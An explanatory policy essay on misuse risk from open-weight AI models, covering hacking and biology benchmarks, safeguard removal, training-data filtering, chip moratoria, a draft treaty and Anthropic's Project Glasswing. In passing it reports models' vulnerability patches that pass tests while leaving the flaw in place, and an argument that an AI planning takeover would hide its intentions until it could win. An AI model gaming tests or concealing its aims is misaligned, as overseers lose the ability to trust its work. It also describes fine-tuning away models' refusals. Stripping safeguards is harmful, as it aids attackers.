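One small comparison suggests that the open-weight models aren't far behind. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' reports on a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each scored 85% at their highest effort settings, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. The comparison used only one question and one judge, and it tested how well models summarize research,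 which is very different from helping someone through a failed experiment.

### Getting more out of old weights

Even if all new training stopped, people could still get better results from existing models by fine-tuning them, giving them better tools and running them for longer on each problem.

In the gpt-oss study, fine-tuning and web search raised the model's biology scores substantially without a new base model. Wallace and colleagues also cite research in which better supporting software improved models' hacking, for example by having one copy of a model plan an attack and assign parts of it to other copies. Programmers can write such software years after a release and use it with the old weights. Newer AI models can help with this work too. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding assistants are lowering the skill people need to modify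 specialized biology models.

More computation at run time mostly means longer attempts or more of them. On The Last Ones, UK AISI let each model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and models generally got further the more they used. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers can afford repeated attempts at these prices. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, after ten attempts and about 90% after 22.

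That calculation overstates the attacker's chances. One success in ten is a very rough measure of the true rate, and failed attempts on a live network may alert the people who run it. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag set. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay hidden on someone else's system.

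More computation doesn't always help. Having gpt-oss answer a biology question many times and taking the most common answer didn't improve its scores. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a newer Claude model as far as step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. None of the methods that Wallace and colleagues tried brought gpt-oss up to o3's level in hacking. K3, a month later, got six steps further than GLM-5.2. So far, new models seem to have added more to what hackers can do than improvements to old ones have. This supports the argument that a pause should also bind open-weight developers, because most of the future danger would come from models that don't exist yet.

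### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Open-weight developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data, for example by leaving out papers on how to make pathogens more dangerous. If that works, removing the model's refusals would expose little dangerous information.

The results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats. In one, which shared some authors with their paper, filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering as more robust than "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after a model has acquired it. Training the model on fewer than 100 examples can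 reverse unlearning.

Filtering did not work for gpt-oss. OpenAI had screened the training text for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI hadn't made the same cuts. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Stricter filtering might have done better, since a model can still learn from the half of a dataset that remains.

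Anyone who has the filtered-out material can also train the model on it. GovAI expects filtering to slow or deter people who want to misuse biology models but not to block them, because much of the removed data is public. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in models trained on biological data in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, and Casper and colleagues count the results as evidence that filtering out a niche topic doesn't give lasting protection. Removing an entire field of science seems to work better, but it makes the model useless to people who work in that field.

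Filtering looks even less promising against hacking. A model that can find and fix flaws in a company's software has most of the skills needed to attack that software. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is very valuable commercially, so developers have little reason to remove it.

Another approach is tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Knaan Harpaz writes that there are no known techniques for this and no promising research directions. That is too pessimistic, given the results on filtering, but neither group of researchers claims to have a solution. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it a lot of work. Bengio and colleagues call the protections for open-weight models immature.

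Making safeguards harder to remove could still be worthwhile. A safeguard that takes a specialist team months to undo would stop many lone extremists, even if it didn't stop a government. But every leading open-weight developer would have to adopt it, because an attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest protection. It also wouldn't affect models like Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

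### How much a released model adds

Released weights matter less if their marginal risk is low, meaning they give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes marginal risk as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach.

If existing open-weight models add little to what people can already find through search engines and libraries, then a labs-only pause leaves little risk in place by not recalling them. Its main weakness would be that it lets other developers train better models. The marginal-risk argument therefore answers only the first part of the case against a labs-only pause.

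Marginal risk is also easy to misuse when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully say its release adds only three points. After ten releases, the best available model scores thirty points higher, though no single release looked reckless. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Today a developer would compare its new model with Kimi K3, so it could release one far better at hacking than gpt-oss and still report a small marginal risk.

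Tests also can't easily show that a model adds no misuse risk. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can tighten a closed model's safeguards if it later decides the danger is real, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to judge the danger correctly before release.

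### Stopping the production of chips

Many people who accept the argument against a labs-only pause want a wider one. By 2023 some were saying that an ideal pause would be global and legally enforced, and would cover algorithmic innovations and hardware for large training runs as well as the training of more capable models. One reason was that better methods and more chips would accumulate during a ban on large runs alone. Developers could use all of them at once when the ban ended, and AI might then advance faster than if nobody had paused.

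Knaan Harpaz proposes restricting the supply of AI chips. Ideas and code spread freely, and data centres are fairly easy to hide, but advanced chip factories are not. Each costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Governments could therefore stop the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters by controlling exports of those machines and making agreements with chip manufacturers.

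Existing chips would keep running under this moratorium, so AI services could continue, but the largest possible training runs would stop growing. Knaan Harpaz expects open-weight developers to suffer more than frontier labs because they own fewer chips and rely on buying or renting more. He would lift the moratorium gradually to avoid a sudden jump. One of his tentative conditions for lifting it is a proven way to stop people from removing the safeguards in released weights.

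The moratorium would leave some misuse risk in place because open-weight developers would keep the chips they have, and better methods would let them do more with those chips every year. Knaan Harpaz partly acknowledges this, conceding that efficient training methods could make the moratorium irrelevant and that existing chip stockpiles may already be large enough for dangerous training runs. Models that improve by computing for longer at run time would add to the problem, because people could run them on ordinary hardware.

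Knaan Harpaz puts the economic damage from a halt in the trillions of dollars, with a probable recession. Data centre chips also serve weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific research, and AI investment accounted for between 20% and 40% of US economic growth in 2025. A halt long enough to matter could ruin chip companies and put many people out of work, so any elected government would find it hard to sustain. China might also refuse to join. Knaan Harpaz thinks it has reason to agree, since it is behind in chips and a freeze would stop the gap from widening, but he admits that he can't guarantee it.

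### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine limits on training, chips and research in a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Its limits on training depend on the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods and needs permission from US and Chinese inspectors |
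| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that a developer couldn't train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Training them took about four and five times as much compute, respectively, as the treaty would allow. The threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill is ten times as high as MIRI's. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave room for algorithmic progress, and the treaty's technical body could change it later. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would similarly let an international agency lower its compute limit as methods improve.

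To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them if necessary. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would show whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy them. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with small unregistered clusters would find it hard to train a prohibited model.

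The treaty also restricts research, because Scher and colleagues think the limits on chips would otherwise stop working. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Inspectors who began by tracking clusters of 16 H100s would have to track clusters of about five after one year, and hardware less powerful than a single H100 after three. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. The treaty would ban or control work on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites and on more efficient AI chips. People couldn't publish, teach or fund the prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

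The treaty would deal with most of the risk from future open-weight models but less of the risk from existing ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose weights are public. The treaty would only prevent large amounts of further training.

The rules on chips might help a little more, because they also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips. Even compressed to half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, so running the model entirely on AI chips would require a registered cluster. But gpt-oss-120b, compressed in the same way, would take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. Inspectors would also find it much harder to tell what people are using a model for than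 whether they are training a new one. Scher and colleagues say that once a model capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as training, but their draft mostly doesn't cover use.

Finding the chips could be difficult too. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could easily spot a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably spot one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think detection may become quite difficult below 100, even though their limit is 16. When a reader asked how hard it would be to hide training spread across several sites, Knaan Harpaz replied that he didn't believe anyone could verify limits on software or compute, so he wanted to stop chip production instead. Enforcing the ban on research would mean interviewing and watching the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary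 skills.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead in AI. They also say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They accept these drawbacks because they consider loss of control over superintelligent AI a different class of risk from misuse, which they think humanity would probably survive. Someone who wants a pause only to reduce misuse would have to accept the same drawbacks to prevent a smaller disaster.

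## The view that the lag should be used to prepare defences, without a pause

People who find those drawbacks too great can let the frontier keep advancing and prepare for open-weight models to catch up. In the meantime, companies can fix their software, and governments can stock up on masks and rehearse restoring the power supply. On this view, the most important factor is how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a capability.

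### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. She agrees that AI could soon make it much easier for terrorists to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens. But she thinks it would be a mistake to try to keep models that can help with this away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

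A government can track who is closest to the most advanced AI by watching the few largest training runs, which keep getting more expensive. But misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner says a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip just a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

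Nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that these controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no similar lasting bottleneck if better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Toner would therefore accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and would prepare for them.

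She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability somewhat, and she approves of the current situation, in which open equivalents of the newest closed models appear only months or years later. The other is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon. With a good forecast, defenders can start work before any model has the capability, so the buffer can be longer than the time between the first closed model that has it and the first open-weight one.

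Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, and they divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. If terrorists wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance would make the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence would stop the attack from succeeding, perhaps because the power company had already used AI to find and fix flaws in its systems. Remedy would limit the damage afterwards, through drills for restarting the grid and backup generators in hospitals, which work equally well whether the attackers used a downloaded model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

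Preparing defences takes time because somebody has to identify the threat, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking. They recommend that AI companies release frontier models in stages and that governments encourage the companies to give defenders access to AI systems. If defenders have better models than attackers, they might find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

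### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried using the lag to prepare defences in April 2026. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it delayed the model's public release without pausing training. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

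The model soon found serious flaws that people had missed for years. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed these flaws by the time Anthropic announced the project.

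Some partners also fixed flaws in their own code quickly. According to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Businesses using a publicly available Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these businesses could change their own code directly, whereas outsiders who find flaws in open-source software usually have to contact volunteers and persuade them to make the fixes.

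Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Alan Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May 22 figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. The latest count is for November 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
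| Reported flaws known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled because maintainers fixed 532 flaws between the two dates and received 3,491 new reports. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Anthropic has many more to send, because its models have found 37,966 possible flaws and outside security firms have checked only 6,376 of them.

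VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts even fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It lists 217, with just 15 added since early September. Patrick Cornelißen explains in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck's figure covers only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, so the project as a whole has done better than the table suggests.

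Some of the backlog is also harmless. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. However, a released fix protects only the people who install it.

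AI may eventually speed up the repair of software flaws too, but the early results are poor. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Often they repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

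A few months seem to be long enough for a well-staffed company to remove many flaws from software it controls, but not for open-source projects, which much of the internet relies on, to do the same. Open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, according to Alexander Barry of Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By November 2, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly seven months. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If one of them publishes its weights on that schedule, thousands of reported flaws will probably still be unfixed.

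It is less clear how much harm would follow. Of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding, it knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Criminals may prefer easier methods, such as stolen passwords. But most have not yet had a model that could turn a flaw into a working attack as well as Mythos Preview can.

### How a labs-only pause could use up the head start

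Glasswing was possible because the first company to reach Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability keeps its weights private. Suppose the leading labs had all stopped training as soon as Mythos Preview was finished. Defenders could still have used it, and if the pause had slowed open-weight developers, defenders would have had longer to fix the vulnerabilities it found. But those developers would eventually have matched Mythos Preview and then surpassed it. The next big advance in hacking would then have appeared first in an open-weight model, which criminals could have downloaded on the same day as defenders.

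An open-weight developer could reduce this problem by giving defenders its model months before publishing the weights. There is little sign that the leading open-weight developers plan to do this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

Some people aren't worried about attackers and defenders getting a model at the same time. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, described systems that can fend off millions of attacks after stopping one, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Glasswing backlog supports his view, since even programmers with a detailed report of a flaw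 often took months to fix it.

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose made a broader objection in *AI pause will likely backfire*. Belrose was mainly concerned with keeping AI under human control, but much of the argument also applies to misuse. Belrose first distinguishes the pause that governments would probably adopt from an ideal one, which would bind every country able to build powerful AI. Belrose thinks the ideal pause is very unlikely, because each country would gain a great deal by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating.

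If only some Western countries paused, Belrose expects that the least cautious researchers would work for labs elsewhere, perhaps remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to get ahead while they could. Their progress would limit how long the pause could last, and as they caught up, political pressure would make it hard to end the pause gradually.

If the leading labs pause and resume training only when open-weight developers have almost caught up, they will have lost most of the head start that made Glasswing possible. Until they rebuild it, defenders will get less warning of each new capability than they would have without a pause.

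Belrose also fears the sudden jump that better chips could cause when a pause ends. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in a decade. Several dangerous capabilities could then arrive close together, so defenders would have to prepare for all of them at once. This is a much smaller concern for a short pause, since one year at the same rate adds only about a third.

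The argument has reappeared in the debate over the Sanders–Casar bill's approach. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Free Beacon, accuses Sanders of letting other countries overtake American companies when he should be helping Americans stay ahead in finding and fixing flaws.

Supporters of a pause have answered Belrose mostly by proposing better pauses. David Manheim, who took part in the same 2023 debate, suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve small systems quickly and check frontier models for dangerous abilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* adds that a pause might last only until such an agency exists, with chip restrictions for countries that won't cooperate. The end of the pause would then not depend on rivals catching up, provided the agency was set up before they did.

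The newer proposals from Anthropic and MIRI would bind developers in more than one country, so they would be harder for a rival to exploit than the pause Belrose had in mind. But Belrose opposes even an achievable worldwide pause, arguing that the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

### Whether smaller incidents would come first

Early attacks might also give defenders some warning. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, and that campaigners who demand burdensome precautions too early use up their influence and usually lose. He would therefore push for early action only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

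Alexander thinks AI takeover meets that condition. An AI that planned to seize power would try to hide its intentions until it could win, so people might see no small attempts beforehand, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Misuse is different because criminals don't wait for one another. If open-weight models make hacking much easier, some people will use them badly or greedily at first and do billions of dollars of damage. He expects governments to panic and ban open-weight models long before hackers can bring down the internet.

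Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists have been very bad at it, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. The classic agents, anthrax, ricin and botulinum, don't spread from person to person the way a pandemic virus does. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might kill two. He thinks even that would make the government act.

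His own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is very rare and AI is improving very fast. There might be no attack between the time AI doubles an attacker's effectiveness and the time it multiplies it by a thousand. The likelihood depends on how often people try. Suppose attempts occur at random about once every two years, and AI takes one year to go from the first level to the second. The chance of no attempt in that year is then e^(−0.5), or about 61%. If AI also leads more people to try, so that attempts occur twice a year, the chance falls to e^(−2), or about 14%.

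These rates are made up, but they show why Alexander's answer matters so much to his case. He expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would get people's attention even if attacks didn't become more frequent. An increase in attacks is plausible, since a person who would never have managed one alone might try with a capable assistant. His point about hacking is less reassuring, because a government alarmed by hacking might pay for better software security and do nothing about pathogens.

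A ban after the first attack would also come too late for any model that people had already downloaded. Waiting for a warning works only if the first attack involves a model too weak to cause a catastrophe and the government acts before a much stronger one is published. With open-weight models only months behind the frontier, it might have less than a year. Governments can't count on the first attack being small. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern.

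The warnings may already have started in hacking. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the "Black October" of 2026, when many critical flaws became public, including some in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources have since gone into patching, and he takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. This reaction is much milder than the ban Alexander expects, though Lambert was writing only days later.

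### When a pause would help defenders prepare

Supporters of a pause can use much of the same evidence. Glasswing showed that finding flaws is now far easier than fixing them, and a stronger model mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. A pause in frontier development could give maintainers time to fix the flaws today's models have already found before a better model found thousands more. This would help only if open-weight developers slowed down too, because attackers could otherwise search the same code with models that kept improving.

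The case for extra time is stronger in biology. Toner's list of possible defences includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. A government can buy masks within a few months, but researchers have pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades. Even in the emergency of 2020, Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine nearly eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. An open-weight lag of about half a year is too short to develop a vaccine.

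Most of these defences don't require access to the dangerous model. Defenders needed Mythos Preview or something like it to find the flaws it could find, but they only need to know that the danger is coming to build a vaccine factory or stockpile masks. Toner thought in 2025 that this was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens. A pause that delayed both the closed model and the open-weight one by two years would give hospitals and vaccine makers two more years to prepare. Software companies would get no extra time with the new model, though they could use those years for general improvements such as backups and faster updates.

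In her essay, Toner argues against trying to stop the spread of AI forever, and a temporary pause is compatible with most of her argument. One reader replied by asking why the world shouldn't slow down if countries can coordinate at all, since society's ability to adapt doesn't grow exponentially just because technology does. Toner says that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Anyone who expects AI to advance that quickly has a reason to want a pause as well as better defences.

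But extra time helps only if people use it. If Alexander is right that the public hates preparing for disasters, governments might do very little during a two-year pause or a six-month lag. Still, they sometimes act early. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

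## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The time defenders have to prepare depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers measure this lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first scored as high.

For example, Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had come close in August 2025 with 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro exceeded K2.6's score on November 18, 2025, with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind the frontier.

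K2.6 was also about six points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model then on sale, which scored 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the gap to almost eight points, although K2.6's lag in time had grown by only three days.

The lag in months and the gap in points can also diverge over longer periods. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is almost 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which was less than seven months older. At those two rates, a developer who stayed exactly six months behind the frontier would have seen the gap in points roughly double. The lag is the better guide to how long defenders have to prepare, while the gap in points better shows how much stronger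 their models are than an attacker's on a given day.

### General estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven points, since January 2023. It found an average lag of four months, or eight points, for January to May 2026.

For each day in the later period, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous because an open-weight model that is probably somewhat worse still counts as level. When they required the open-weight model to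 score higher outright, the average lag was six months.

The choice of rule therefore matters more than the apparent change from three months to four. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. In October 2025 OpenAI's o3 was about six points behind GPT-5 on the index, and by May 2026 it was less than three points behind, though neither model had changed. A one-point difference between the two estimates of the gap doesn't mean much.

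Other general estimates are a little longer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a range of four to eight months, based on outside data. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

All these figures are for the largest open-weight models, which need a lot of expensive hardware. The same page lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. An amateur with only a gaming computer may therefore wait longer for a capability than someone who can rent a server.

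### Public tests and private ones

Researchers compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026 and found that open-weight models were about 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. The questions in a public benchmark are on the internet, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not, while the owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret.

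The researchers set a series of target scores for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each target, they measured the time between a closed model first reaching it and an open-weight model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several targets in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. They made about 110 such measurements.

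The most likely reason for the difference is that open-weight developers train more heavily for public tests. Some may fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Others may keep adjusting a model until it does well on similar questions, which is legitimate but makes the score a poor predictor of how well the model does other tasks.

CAISI found an example of this in GLM-5.2. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91%. That test is now too easy to separate leading models, so their scores would be close despite a real difference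 in ability, even if nobody had trained for it.

Private tests have their own problems, which would make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often use open-weight models hosted by outside companies that promise not to store data. If a host has set up a model badly, the model scores lower than it should. Some supposedly private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI, for example, had access to questions from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

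Even so, the private figure is probably the better guide to misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a particular company needs a model that can handle a network it wasn't trained on. The researchers suspected that the lag on real work is even longer, because closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

### Hacking

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. UK AISI's first public estimate, published in July 2026, used two kinds of test. One was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The other was a set of 70 shorter tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code.

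Of the 70 tasks, 18 are suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both were further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in hacking even when it was new.

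UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. The lag shrank even though closed models improved quickly up to February 2026.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ.

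UK AISI trusts the 70 tasks more than its simulated networks, because it has only a few networks. When a model stalls partway through a network, the testers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the newest closed models in the comparison dated from February, and in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. It warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers would match those advances as quickly.

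CAISI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tests. It places models on a single scale by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task 20% of the time would solve it about 71% of the time with 400 more points. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, a lag of six months.

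CAISI also tested Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which gives a model credit for each step towards a full exploit. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available credit and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI two weeks later, Kimi K3 earned 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

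### GLM-5.3

Most of the remaining gap to Mythos Preview closed within a month. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. According to traeai, Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same abilities help both attackers and defenders, and promised that selected security partners would evaluate the model first.

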